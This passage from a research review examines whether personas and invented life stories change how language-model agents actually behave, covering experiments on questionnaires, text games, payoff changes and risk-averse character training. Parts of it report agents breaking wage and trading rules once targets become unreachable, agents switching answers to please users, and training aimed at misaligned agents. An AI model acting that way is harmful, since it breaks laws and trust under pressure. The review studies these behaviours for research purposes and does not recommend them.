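- **Sycophancy:** the model answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's opposing opinion, and the researchers count how often it switches.

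Each model took the tests 27 times: three runs for each combination of three ordinary system prompts and three randomness settings. The researchers checked whether higher scores on a trait went with more or less of each behaviour. About 24% of these links were statistically significant, and 52% of the significant ones had the same direction as in studies of people, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

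A further experiment gave the models personas that were lists of trait words, such as words for an agreeable person, with no backstory. The lists came in three prompt formats from earlier research. The researchers tested how well a model's scores predicted whether a run had used the persona, estimating a coefficient β for each score. An increase of one standard deviation in a score multiplies the odds that the run used the persona by e^β.

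The agreeable persona was easy to detect from the questionnaire but almost undetectable from the behaviour. For self-reported agreeableness, β was 3.95, so each standard deviation multiplied the odds by about 52. For sycophancy, β was 0.03 (p = 0.67), which multiplies the odds by 1.03. A persona high in self-regulation also changed the questionnaire answers but not the number of cards turned over.

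The coefficient for sycophancy ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 across the three prompt formats, and the highest value was statistically significant. That effect is small compared with the change in self-reports, but claiming there was no effect would be too strong.

### How much the result proves

The correlations are weaker evidence than the persona experiment. Studies of people compare individuals whose traits differ. Here, the 27 runs of one model differed only in the general system prompt and in chance, and instruction tuning had already made the Big Five answers 40% less variable than those of base models. We wouldn't expect a trait that varies so little to predict much. The persona experiment avoids this problem because the researchers changed the trait on purpose.

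People would also have produced few significant links, because their traits predict single acts only weakly, but more of those links would probably have run in the expected direction. If the true correlation were 0.20, a test with 27 observations would be significant only about 17% of the time, but around 99% of the significant results would have the right sign. Weak human correlations therefore don't explain a figure of 52%, unless the researchers' expectations about people were often wrong.

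Larger models did somewhat better. The direction matched the human one in 43 to 50% of cases for the smaller Llama and Qwen models, 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B, the largest Qwen model. Only Qwen3-235B was clearly above chance. With 12 models and 95% confidence intervals, however, at least one would stand out by luck nearly half the time.

The persona experiment also tested only sycophancy and risk. The assistant persona is already agreeable, so telling it to be agreeable may change little. *MemoryForge*'s action scores had a similar ceiling. A better test would have used a quarrelsome persona, or a task in which agreeable people make concessions against their own interests.

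In a 2026 follow-up by much of the same team, Kocielnik and colleagues asked 11 models about their intentions in the specific task, such as whether they intended to turn cards over carefully. When the answers stayed in the context window during the task, they correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average across risk, honesty and sycophancy, about the same as in humans. Even in that setup, Big Five scores predicted almost nothing about behaviour.

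When the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation for honesty fell only from 0.67 to 0.53, but the correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07. The models' answers about sycophancy were fairly similar in both settings, but their behaviour was not. In the shared conversation, the questionnaire had probably worked as an instruction, so that a model followed the policy it had just endorsed. The correlation for Qwen3-235B, the exception in the earlier study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14 over all the tasks.

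Kocielnik and colleagues also tried 30 character descriptions covering different occupations, backgrounds and personalities. These made self-reports more stable between conversations in 75% of model-task combinations. But they did not restore the link between self-report and behaviour in any model that had lost it, and the correlation for honesty fell further, to 0.38.

So the follow-up supports the original warning about questionnaires, but it also shows that better questions can predict some behaviour. It doesn't show whether personas change behaviour, because a persona could greatly change an agent's choices in ways that its questionnaire answers don't predict.

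### One investigation, three stories

A more direct test is to give an agent the same persona in several tasks and record what it does. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, built three text games with the same structure: a student investigates a disease on a tropical island, a support engineer looks for a computer fault, and a detective solves a diamond theft in a mansion.

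Every game has four stages, in which the agent works out the type of problem, the specific problem, its source and the solution. For the theft, these are the type of crime, the suspect, the location and the method. At each turn the agent can read a document, talk to someone, run a test or move to another place. It can use each source only once per stage. Between stages, the software clears the agent's context, keeping only the last answer.

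The ten personas were learning-style descriptions of about 80 words, plus a short reminder at each stage. One prefers conversation, another hands-on testing, and another looks at the big picture. Again, none has a life story. The 1,890 sessions covered seven scenarios, with three runs of each, and three models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B).

The story had a very large effect. The table shows how GPT-4o divided its actions, averaged over all personas. Moving makes up the rest.

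| Game | Reading | Talking | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 24% | 29% | 6% |
| Computer fault | 58% | 6% | 7% |
| Theft | 39% | 18% | 19% |

The other two models showed the same pattern. The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. The only exception was how often Llama moved, for which the persona explained slightly more of the variation than the story did.

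Wang and colleagues call these tendencies narrative priors and trace them to the training text, in which doctors consult people, engineers read documentation and detectives examine evidence. They predicted that a fourth game, about a kitchen inspector, would produce more talking than the average of the other three, and it did (21% of actions compared with 18%). They also replaced the names of the actions with codes such as ACTION_ALPHA. The differences between the stories remained, and talking in the disease game rose from 31% to 52%. This check had only 21 sessions, but it suggests that the setting drives the behaviour, not the word "talk".

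These habits were not always good strategy. Agents that read more in the computer game succeeded more often with all three models. But agents that talked more in the disease game, or tested more in the theft game, succeeded less often with two of the three models. Useful clues can be in different places even in games with the same structure, so some of the variation may have been sensible adaptation, though clearly not all of it.

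An agent can have a disposition even if the story has a large effect. In the refund table from the first section, the context explains about twice as much variation as the memory does, even for the agent with a true disposition.

Within a single game, the personas mattered. In the disease game, some of Llama's personas always failed and others always succeeded. To see whether these effects carried over to other games, Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise personas from 16 measures of behaviour. It was right 31.9% of the time when tested on the same game it was trained on, but 10.4% of the time when tested on a different game, about the 10% expected by chance.

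The classifier probably made the mistake described in the refund example, comparing across contexts without adjusting the baseline. After training on the computer game, where hardly anyone talks, it labelled 97% of sessions in the disease game, where every persona talks more, as the persona that prefers conversation. The low score therefore reflects the effect of the story as well as any loss of the persona, so some of the persona may still have carried over.

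### Consistency and behavioural anchors

Wang and colleagues' consistency index corrects for this. It first measures how far a persona departs from the average persona in the same game. For persona *p*, game *g* and behaviour *f*,

z(p, g, f) = [b(p, g, f) − mean(g, f)] / SD(g, f)

Here b is the persona's average on that behaviour, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all ten personas. If personas talk in 29% of actions on average in a game, with a standard deviation of 5 points, one that talks in 34% scores +1. The index is then the average correlation between a persona's 16 scores in one game and its scores in another:

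consistency(p) = average of corr(z(p, g), z(p, h)) over the three pairs of games g and h

A value of 1 means that the persona stands out in the same ways in every game, and a value near 0 means that its profile in one game does not help predict its profile in another. The conversational persona had the highest average over the three models, at 0.44, and the big-picture persona had the lowest, at −0.13. Randomly shuffling the persona labels produced values below 0.33 in 95% of cases.

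Several of Llama's personas easily passed that mark, with the conversational persona reaching 0.80, but none of GPT-4o's passed it. The confident persona scored 0.73 with Llama and −0.15 with GPT-OSS-120B, so the same description can produce a fairly stable pattern in one model and little or none in another.

To explain the differences, Wang and colleagues looked for behavioural anchors, meaning behaviours on which a persona differs from the average by at least 0.3 standard deviations in the same direction in every game. Llama's conversational persona had six, and its big-picture persona had none. One of the available actions directly matches a preference for conversation, but none matches big-picture thinking.

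The number of anchors explained 65% of the variation in consistency, but this figure is less impressive than it looks because both quantities come from the same scores. A persona that departs from the average in the same direction in every game almost by definition tends to have a high correlation between games.

The word counts also show that concrete language alone doesn't make a persona consistent. The persona that tries to cover every source has four action words but ranked ninth of ten in consistency, because those words point to every action at once. The quick, intuitive persona has no action words but ranked second, evidently because its habit of skimming and moving on still set it apart. A useful description seems to make the agent favour some available actions over others, usually but not always by naming them.

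### Taking out the action words

The best evidence for anchors comes from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues rewrote the conversational persona without the words "conversation" and "discussion". The new version values "collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making" and still prefers shared understanding to written sources. They ran 63 sessions of each version with GPT-4o.

Consistency fell from 0.22 to 0.01, a drop of 95%. The interval for the absolute drop ran from 0.04 to 0.38, so the wording very probably mattered, but the 95% figure is highly uncertain. Shuffled labels sometimes produce consistency above 0.22, and most of the drop came from one pair of games.

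The amount of talking is easier to interpret. The table shows how far each version was above the average persona, in standard deviations.

| Game | Original wording | Abstract wording |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | +0.31 | +0.12 |
| Computer fault | +0.88 | +0.34 |
| Theft | +0.72 | +0.15 |

Agents given the abstract version still talked more than average in all three games, but the excess was only about a third as large as with the original. Removing the words thus weakened the tendency, though the rewrite is also full of academic jargon, which may have made the persona harder to apply regardless of its abstractness. A plain sentence about valuing other people's views would have been a cleaner comparison.

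A similar rewrite of the persona that covers every source cut its consistency by 57%, from 0.86 to 0.37. But elsewhere *The Story Shapes the Agent* reports a consistency of about zero for this persona with the same model. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the second experiment adds little support.

Direct orders worked better than descriptions but did not cancel the effect of the story. When Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to make at least 60% of its actions a particular type, that type became more common in eight of nine combinations of order and game. The exception was the order to run tests in the theft game, which made no difference because the agents already tested more there than in the other games. Even under the same order, the share of the requested type varied by 17 to 27 percentage points between games.

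### Characters with something at stake

The learning-style personas were brief, and they all described people willing to carry out the investigation. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested much fuller characters whose goals conflicted. They took 40 short stories and drama scripts, stopped each one about 50% to 70% of the way through, and had a model describe the main characters as they were at that point. Each description covers traits, values, relationships, goals, if-then tendencies, turning points and first-person memories, so it is close to a full backstory.

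One character, Sela, is a shopkeeper's daughter in a town that has pumped its lake dry. She remembers filling a family's empty cistern and being chased away for stealing fruit in a wealthy neighbourhood. Six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, each played the characters from the stopping point onwards without a script.

The researchers reran 3,846 decisions that had consequences, this time without the persona. The model kept the events so far and the character's name, location and factual memories, but not the traits, values or goals. A judge model then rated how forceful each action was on a five-point scale from yielding to crossing a line, for example by threats, theft or deception. It also judged, without seeing the action, which points on the scale would suit the persona. The main analysis used the 2,824 decisions by characters who had shown in interviews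 that they still knew who they were.

In about three-quarters of these decisions, the model's action already suited the character without the persona. In the remaining quarter, five of the models followed the persona 54 to 68% of the time, and Gemini did so 36% of the time. Overall, the persona changed fewer than one decision in five.

The next table pools all six models and shows how often the action matched the step the persona called for, with and without the persona in the prompt. The last column is D(c) for that action, in percentage points.

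| Persona calls for | Share of decisions | With persona | Without persona | D(c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding | 4.5% | 67% | 59% | +8 |
| Holding back | 6.8% | 69% | 66% | +3 |
| Pressing on | 52.9% | 86% | 80% | +6 |
| Opposing openly | 18.3% | 85% | 70% | +15 |
| Crossing a line | 17.5% | 80% | 66% | +14 |

The effect is positive in every row and largest when the character is supposed to be forceful, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a persona changes only how a model talks. But the model's own caution also affects what the agent does. When the persona called for crossing a line, the agent did something milder in 20% of cases. Only 7 of the 240 continuations ended with a character achieving a goal, while 39 of the 40 original stories resolved their central conflict.

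Zhang and colleagues treat the share of changed decisions in the table as a lower limit on the personas' effect, because even the version without the persona continued a history that the persona had helped to create. For example, by the time the researchers removed Sela's values, she might already be in a confrontation that those values had led to.

The more serious limitation for invented autobiographies is that *ANIMASK* kept the factual memories in the prompt in both conditions. It can therefore show what traits, values and goals add to a character with a past, but not what the past adds. It also tests many decisions within one story, so it doesn't show whether Sela would be equally persistent as a refund agent.

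*ANIMASK* agrees with *The Personality Illusion* on self-reports. The characters' interview answers averaged between 87 and 96 out of 100 and did not get worse as the stories went on. But the persona was no more likely to change the choices of characters who described their traits more accurately. The correlation ranged from −0.22 to 0.09, depending on the model. For example, Isolde Varne, a character who puts her own supremacy above any moral limit, got a perfect score for her traits in every interview. But she backed down at a moment that called for force, as the model did without her persona.

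### Other evidence that choices can change

Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, gave Llama 3.3 70B personas that stated an attitude to risk and an intention to seek or avoid it. The agent then chose a position from 1 to 9 in which to look for food, with higher positions offering more food but a greater chance of attack. Its average position was 3.1 with the cautious persona, 4.5 with the neutral one and 7.2 with the risk-seeking one, compared with 4.3 with no persona and 4.9 for people.

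A short prompt produced this large change in behaviour, whereas a persona high in self-regulation had no clear effect in the card game in *The Personality Illusion*. This may be because self-regulation is only indirectly related to risk, while Okada and colleagues' personas explicitly described how the agent intended to handle it. Okada and colleagues also selected the three personas from eight, choosing those that produced clearly different levels of risk-taking, so the result doesn't show how much a typical description would change behaviour.

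Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *More Than Just Style* that a language model's personality affects its decisions. They used direct preference optimisation to train four small models towards the "Thinking" or "Feeling" type of the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, then tested them on tasks outside the training data. The Feeling version of Llama 3.2 3B asked for more information in 75% of conversations about film recommendations, compared with 6% for the Thinking version. Scores on general ability tests hardly changed.

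Liu and colleagues then prompted the trained models to show the opposite type. In 73.9% of 138 comparisons, the model's choices still differed from the original model's in the direction the training had produced. In one task, the model chose between two machines, one of which it knew less about. Given the Thinking prompt, the original Llama picked the less familiar machine in 79% of cases and the Feeling-trained version did so in 66%. This comparison is fair because only the training differs. The 73.9% figure is harder to interpret because it compares the trained model given the opposing prompt to the original model given no prompt.

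The trained effects don't amount to an obvious single trait either. In three of the four models, the Feeling version took bigger gambles in lotteries than the Thinking version, yet in all four it was more reluctant to pick the less familiar machine. The training clearly affected choices outside its subject matter, but it would have been hard to predict how from the label "Feeling" alone.

### When a persona makes a difference

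These findings conflict less than they appear to. A persona can change a decision only if the character and the assistant would choose differently. If they already agree in three-quarters of cases, as in *ANIMASK*, a persona that determines the choice in 60% of the remaining cases changes 15% of decisions overall. A study with one or two tasks could easily miss those decisions, while a study of a few dilemmas on which the character and the assistant disagree could make the persona seem to control every decision.

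The persona also has to be relevant to the task. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of writing personas for simulated users in security and privacy studies. Personas prepared with the scenario in mind did substantially better on tests of behaviour, but their effect on attitude questions varied between models. The behaviour score rewards agents for reacting to a change in the situation in the same direction as people, even if the agents overreact. By the formula, a score above 95 requires an action to be more than 63 times as common in one situation as in the other. Relevant personas may therefore make agents more responsive to the situation without making their behaviour realistic.

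Concrete wording helps because the model does not have to work out what a trait means in a new setting. An agent that prefers conversation can look for someone to talk to in a hospital or a server room, but one that values the big picture has to decide what that implies each time, which gives the story around the task more influence on the answer. The advantage disappears if the next task does not allow the preferred action, so a persona built around conversation may have no effect on an agent that only reads documents.

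The choice of character also matters. According to the persona selection model, a description is evidence about who is acting. Sela's theft and her anger at the wealthy are stronger evidence of a distinct character than the word "agreeable", which already fits the ordinary assistant. Researchers' selections affect the results for a similar reason. Zhang and colleagues picked stories whose characters had conflicting goals. When Wang and colleagues kept only the five most consistent personas, recognition in a new game doubled to 21%.

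This suggests that someone writing a past for the refund agent should pay attention to what the narrator did after an event. A memory of losing money to a customer with a missing receipt leaves the agent to work out the lesson. If the memory also includes the narrator responding by asking everyone for written proof, it gives the agent an action it can use with warranty claims and late suppliers too. It is an open question whether this would make the effect carry over, because the experiments on wording used short descriptions of learning styles, not life stories.

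## What happens when the payoffs change

In most of the tests so far, agents gave up little by acting in character. A wary refund agent, for example, has no reason to become less wary if nobody rewards it for approving requests. Real agents work under targets, budgets and bonuses, so it matters how large a reward would make an agent act out of character, and whether an invented past raises that amount.

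### The price of keeping to a value

A simple choice model helps to define stability under incentives. It is only an illustration, with made-up numbers:

P(keep to the value) = σ(v − βΔ)

Here Δ is the extra payoff for departing from the value, v is the strength of the value when Δ = 0, and β is the agent's sensitivity to payoffs. As before, σ maps any number to a number between 0 and 1. The table shows how often four agents keep to the value as Δ grows. The agent without a persona has v = 2 and β = 0.5.

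| Extra payoff Δ | No persona | Style (v and β unchanged) | Disposition (v = 4) | Rigid rule (β = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 88% | 98% | 88% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 88% | 87% |
| 8 | 12% | 12% | 50% | 86% |
| 12 | 2% | 2% | 12% | 85% |

The agent is equally likely to keep to the value or abandon it when Δ = v/β. This threshold is 4 for the agent without a persona and for the one with only a style, 8 for the disposition and 100 for the rigid rule. A value can therefore be stable even if a large enough payoff would make the agent abandon it. To count as giving the agent a stable disposition, the persona must raise the threshold, and must still do so when the task or the type of reward changes. Stability is not always desirable, since few shops would want a refund agent that turned away honest customers whatever the penalty.

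Testing at a single value of Δ can mislead. At Δ = 4, the disposition and the rigid rule are almost identical. The persona's effect D(c) also varies with the temptation, even though the disposition stays the same. It rises from 10 points at Δ = 0 to 38 points at Δ = 4 and 8, then falls back to 10 at Δ = 12. If the temptation is trivial or overwhelming, an experiment will show little effect of any persona.

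*Cash or Comfort?* (2025) measured prices of this kind by offering six models between €0.10 and €1,000 to accept inconveniences such as a delay or pain. It defined the price as the amount at which a model accepts half the time. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fitted a more elaborate choice model of the same family to GPT-4o's decisions. The fitted model includes a weight for choosing as though the other player would make the same choice.

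An agent whose choices stay the same when the payoffs change may be ignoring the payoffs. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. In a modified version, the second player gets 40 points for rejecting, so rejecting any lower offer earns more than accepting it. Twelve models without value personas received the same schedule of offers, from 10 to 50 points. Only one set its acceptance threshold where the 40 points required. Two moved theirs part of the way, two moved it in the wrong direction, and three never had a threshold. With a persona in the prompt, a model like these last three could easily be mistaken for one with firm principles.

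### Four roles and a payoff table

*When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) tests whether agents follow their roles or their payoffs. Four agents running on the same model play one round of an environmental policy game. The industrialist can pollute or produce cleanly, the government can regulate or not, the activist can campaign or save resources, and the citizen can buy green or cheap products. Each agent chooses without seeing the others' choices, and the four choices together have 16 possible outcomes.

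An outcome is a Nash equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only its own action. In 41 of the 53 scenarios, all four players taking the green action is an equilibrium. In the other 12, such as a trade embargo that makes clean production impossible, all four taking the selfish action is an equilibrium. Manoranjan and Gaikwad ran each scenario five times with four small models, with or without personas and with the payoff table shown or hidden.

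The table covers the 12 scenarios that rewarded selfishness. The first figure in each cell is the share of 60 runs that reached an equilibrium, and the second is the share in which all four agents went green.

| Model | Personas, payoffs hidden | Personas, payoffs shown | No personas, payoffs hidden | No personas, payoffs shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0% / 32% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 15% | 90% / 0% |
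| Qwen2.5-7B | 7% / 28% | 0% / 0% | 7% / 18% | 65% / 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% / 45% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 27% | 0% / 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% / 58% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 22% | 0% / 0% |

Agents with personas almost never reached the equilibrium favoured by the payoffs. Without personas and with the payoffs shown, only the Qwen models reached it. Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that assigning agents a role makes them less likely to act on the payoffs.

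With personas and hidden payoffs, all four agents went green in 28 to 58% of runs. When agents with the same personas could see the payoffs, this never happened. So the agents did respond to the incentives, but not enough for all four to act selfishly. A single activist who keeps campaigning can prevent the selfish equilibrium, even if the other three agents act selfishly.

Llama's equilibrium rate was zero in all of these conditions and between 93 and 100% in the scenarios that rewarded green. Its share of all-green outcomes also fell to zero when the payoffs appeared, so its apparent insensitivity to both personas and payoffs comes partly from the measure.

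Without personas, showing the agents the payoffs cut the equilibrium rate in the 41 green scenarios from 96% to 17% for Qwen-32B and from 98% to 50% for Mistral. If removing the personas had simply freed the agents to follow payoffs, they should have gone green wherever the payoffs favoured it. Some of the behaviour without personas may therefore come from misreading a large payoff table, or from a habit of playing selfishly in anything described as a strategic game.

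The paper's results for Qwen-32B also contain a discrepancy. One table lists 54 of the model's 60 runs as equilibria, while another lists no all-selfish outcomes in the same runs. Either one count is wrong or the agents reached some other equilibrium.

### What the personas told the agents

The personas are two sentences long and contain no life story. The industrialist prefers "profitability and flexibility" but could face harsh regulation after repeated scandals. The government risks future crises if it doesn't act, the activist risks losing momentum by staying silent, and the citizen stands to gain cleaner communities in the long term. Each persona gives the agent a reason to go green by adding a consequence to those in the payoff table. An agent that gives weight to these consequences isn't necessarily putting identity above incentives.

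The agents without personas also got different instructions. Their prompt described them as players in a strategic game and told them to choose "based on the payoff information provided". When they were shown the payoff table, they were also told to look for a Nash equilibrium. The experiment therefore compares agents given a character with agents told to follow the payoffs, and that instruction may account for much of the 90-point difference.

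Two of the alternative persona wordings could have helped separate these explanations. One told agents to maximise their payoff and use the persona "only for stylistic reasoning". The other made the industrialist a profit-maximising executive who sees regulation as a threat. But Manoranjan and Gaikwad report only how much the results varied across all seven wordings, which produced an average of between 2.2 and 2.4 different outcomes per scenario.

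In an economic crisis with hidden payoffs, Qwen-7B, playing the industrialist, chose clean production and cited long-term sustainability and corporate responsibility. The industrialist's persona mentions neither, so its green choices more likely came from the assistant persona's default good conduct. In another example, with the payoffs shown, the same model in the same role noted that polluting could earn it 14 or 15 points and chose to pollute.

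With payoffs hidden, the personas raised the share of all-green outcomes in the selfish scenarios by 10 to 37 percentage points, depending on the model. This effect on actions is more than a change of style, but it doesn't establish stable values. The personas pushed in a direction the models already favoured, and the experiment showed or hid the payoffs without raising them in steps, so it can't distinguish a stronger value from a weaker response to payoffs.

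### Life stories in games of sharing

*Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (Moon, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests invented lives more directly. The researchers gave base models long interview-style backstories, produced much as in Kang and colleagues' earlier work and matched to the participants in studies of American party loyalty. In the dictator game, a player divides $10 with a stranger, knowing only which party the stranger supports. In the trust game, whatever the player sends is tripled, and the stranger decides how much to return. The main measure is how much more players give to supporters of their own party than to supporters of the other.

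The backstories brought this partisan gap much closer to the human one. Across 24 comparisons, covering three models, two parties and four sets of human results, the simulated gap differed from the human gap by an average of 0.51 dollars or raffle tickets when the prompt contained only demographic questions and answers, and by 0.17 with the backstories. The improvement was clearest for Republicans in a dictator game from 2014, in which the human participants gave their own party $0.65 more. The personas gave between $0.15 and $0.26 more without a backstory and between $0.58 and $0.73 more with one.

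However, besides giving the backstory, both sets of prompts stated the year of the study, repeated the persona's identity and party, and filtered out implausible answers. When Moon and colleagues removed these additions and kept the backstories, Mistral-Small's gap in a 2015 trust game fell from 0.94 to 0.04, compared with 0.93 for people. The loyalty seems to have depended on reminders as well as on the life described in the interview.

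One of the sample backstories also shows the limits of checking for contradictions. Its narrator is 18, was born in 1984, finished high school in 2003 and is already in their second year of college. Setting the simulation in 2014 or 2019 would make the dates even harder to reconcile.

Two of the human results come from the same 2019 study, which used the same participants and very similar instructions for both games, so comparing them is a modest test of changed payoffs. The average partisan gap was smaller in the trust game than in the dictator game, falling from $2.40 to $1.94 among people and from $2.38 to $1.75 among Mistral-Small's personas. Both groups still showed favouritism when a gift could earn a return, and it shrank by a similar amount in each. But giving in the trust game also depends on whether players expect the stranger to return the money, so the payoffs aren't the only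 difference between the games.

The wording of the instructions affected the personas' party bias more than the year or the participant pool did. The 2014 instructions for the dictator game tell players that the more money they obtain, the more successful they will be. The 2019 instructions omit this and end with the stranger's party in capital letters. Moon and colleagues mixed the instructions, years and participant pools of the two studies and measured the gap between what personas gave to their own party and to the other. The newer wording widened this gap by $1.18 on average, the later year by $0.40, and the participant pool by almost nothing. The personas always favoured their own party, by between $0.72 and $2.38.

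By the definition in the first section, the direction of this effect counts as a disposition, but its size does not. The change in size shouldn't count entirely against the models, because the human gap differs by a similar amount between the two studies. A more serious limitation, as with the earlier survey studies, is that group averages don't show whether the personas that favoured their party most in one game also did so in the other. The stake was always 10 dollars or tickets, so the results also don't show how much a persona would give up to favour its party. The use of base models again makes the results harder to apply to working agents.

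### Training a measured dislike of risk

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* comes closer to a test with rising stakes. The aim is to make a misaligned agent prefer a modest, reliable payment for cooperating over a risky attempt to gain far more. The study specifies the desired preference with a utility function for constant absolute risk aversion:

u(x) = −e^(−αx)

Here x is the change in the agent's wealth in dollars, and α = 0.01. The certainty equivalent of a gamble X is the guaranteed sum that the agent values equally:

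CE(X) = −(1/α) × ln E[e^(−αX)]

E means the average over the possible outcomes. For a coin flip between $100 and nothing, this average is 0.5 × e^(−1) + 0.5 = 0.684, so the certainty equivalent is about $38. The agent should take a sure $40 over the flip. But it should choose a 75% chance of $600, which is worth about $138 to it, over a sure $5. A 10% chance of $100,000 is worth only about $10.50, and a larger prize would add almost nothing. An agent with this preference can turn down bad gambles at any stakes while still taking good ones.

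The training used constitutions of 8 to 13 first-person statements about risk, with no life story. The teacher was a copy of the same model with the constitution in its prompt, and the student's training did not include the numbered gambles used in the main test. These gambles have medium, high or astronomical stakes. In one, the agent chooses between an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000, and loses $70,000 if the chosen gamble fails. The utility function favours the first option.

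The closest thing to an autobiography in the study is a control constitution describing someone who lives in an invented hill town called Larkmoor, looks after its mineral collection and once took two school classes up the ridge. It does not mention risk. The table shows how often each model made the risk-averse choice at medium, high and astronomical stakes with its most successful risk-averse constitution.

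| Model | Untrained | Larkmoor life | Risk-averse character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 25% / 14% / 3% | 28% / 23% / 8% | 86% / 89% / 97% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 18% / 7% / 4% | 35% / 20% / 12% | 85% / 85% / 87% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30% / 21% / 6% | 25% / 24% / 16% | 46% / 42% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45% / 48% / 41% | 47% / 48% / 40% | 57% / 61% / 44% |

The untrained Gemma models became less cautious as the prizes grew, much like the agent without a persona in the choice model. After training, they were at least as cautious at astronomical stakes as at medium ones. The Larkmoor life, which had no bearing on the decisions, raised average caution across the three levels of stakes by only 0 to 13 points. This suggests that the content about risk caused most of the change.

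The large Gemma model scored 97% at astronomical stakes, but two other tests suggest that it learned something closer to a rigid rule than to the intended preference. On gambles that the utility function favours but an overly cautious agent would refuse, its rate of correct choices fell from 82% to 62%. On gambles close to the point of indifference, it was too cautious on every item.

Risk aversion transferred unevenly to other resources. When the stakes were hours of computing time, the share of risk-averse choices rose from 23% to 81% in the large Gemma model and from 19% to 75% in the small one. With lives saved, the share didn't change in the large model and rose from 16% to 32% in the small one. With a user's money, it rose only from 21% to 26% in the large model, and from 23% to 57% in the small one. But under the constitution, the agent should be cautious only with its own resources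 and should follow a user's attitude to risk. The large model's low scores may therefore show that it learned this exception, even though they count as failures on the test.

With the constitution in the prompt, all four models made the risk-averse choice about 85% of the time or more, so the gap between Gemma and Qwen doesn't come from an inability to play the character. Training passed this behavior on to Gemma much more fully than to Qwen. Gemma changed little over the first few million tokens and then improved sharply, whereas Qwen improved early and levelled off. After training, the larger Qwen model's open-ended answers matched its teacher's more closely than those of any other model, yet it made the risk-averse choice only 39% of the time on average, compared with the teacher's 86%. This is another sign that similar answers don't guarantee similar choices, although the model's prose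 may have needed little adjustment to match.

The results also depended on the format of the test. Some versions hid the gamble in a longer piece of work, required a tool call, described the odds in words or asked the model to divide a budget. On these versions, the best Qwen students averaged 90% and 95%, better than their teachers and far above Qwen models trained directly on menus of gambles, which scored 46 to 57%. Tests that use menus may therefore understate what Qwen learned.

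Constitutions written as declarative statements, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better in all four models than procedures beginning with "Whenever" or "When". For the large Gemma model, the six declarative constitutions averaged 80% and the six procedural ones 57%. Adding worked examples generally didn't help and often lowered the rate, while spelling out the utility curve had mixed effects. Kutasov and colleagues found that explaining ethical reasons helps, but the additions here were mostly arithmetic, so the two results don't conflict. The declarative versions also made the large Gemma model refuse more of the good gambles, so part of their advantage came from a general increase in caution.

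### Raising the price in steps

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* raises the stakes in three broad levels. Finer steps would show where an agent gives in. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) used nine levels of private cost for a query in a team task. The model Sol never made the query just short of the predicted break-even point, made it 69% of the time at that point, and always made it beyond that point. Nemotron-3 Ultra responded in the right direction in a related test, but much less sharply. The study didn't vary the persona, but its method would suit comparing an agent with an invented past to the same agent without one.

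*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) comes closer to that comparison because it varied the persona. Models chose between hotel rooms with different prices and features. A student persona generally lowered how much they would pay for a feature. With this persona, Gemini-3.1-Pro always chose the cheapest room, so the study could not estimate how much it would pay for any feature. The persona clearly changed Gemini's choices, but it seemed more like a rule to choose the lowest price than a student's way of budgeting.

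*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) used a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. It multiplied all the payoffs by ten values spanning five orders of magnitude. This scaling shouldn't affect a player who cares only about payoffs, but a player with a fixed attachment to cooperation should betray more often as the temptation grows with the payoffs. The models' cooperation depended on the scale. The same method could compare a cooperative persona with a selfish one. In the choice model, larger stakes can widen or narrow the gap between two agents with different values of v, but can't reverse it if both respond equally to payoffs. If the selfish persona became the more cooperative one at some scale, that would count against a stable disposition.

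Agents can also change abruptly under pressure. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested eight models, without special personas, on targets that became harder to meet legally. In a wage-setting task, three models never paid below the legal minimum, while the other five each did so in at least 47% of runs in the final phase. In a trading task, all eight obeyed the rules at first, but the average violation rate jumped to 87.5% once no legal trade could meet the target. Compliance in the wage task was a poor guide to compliance in the trading task. At most one model could have fully complied at that average, so at least two of the three that never underpaid must have broken the trading rules.

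A higher reward can even strengthen the agent's resistance. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) put agents in the role of auditors and had someone challenge their estimates. The agents yielded in 13% of trials when the challenge came with a neutral message, but in only 3.5% when it came with a career inducement. The offer apparently worked as a warning that their independence was at risk. In the choice model, β would be negative here, so a test of an invented past should vary both rewards that look routine and rewards that resemble bribes.

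None of these experiments gives an agent a life story and then raises the payoff for acting against it. For the refund agent, a developer could increase the bonus for each approval in small steps and find the point at which the agent approves half of the suspicious requests. The developer would also need to test the same agent without the memory and a version with an irrelevant past. *General Social Agents* (2025) used a similar control in games of dividing money, giving some agents tastes for taxidermy and swimming. If the memory of the dishonest customer doubled the bonus needed for refunds and had much the same effect on warranty claims, it would have given the agent a disposition whose strength could be measured in money.

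## What happens over long interactions

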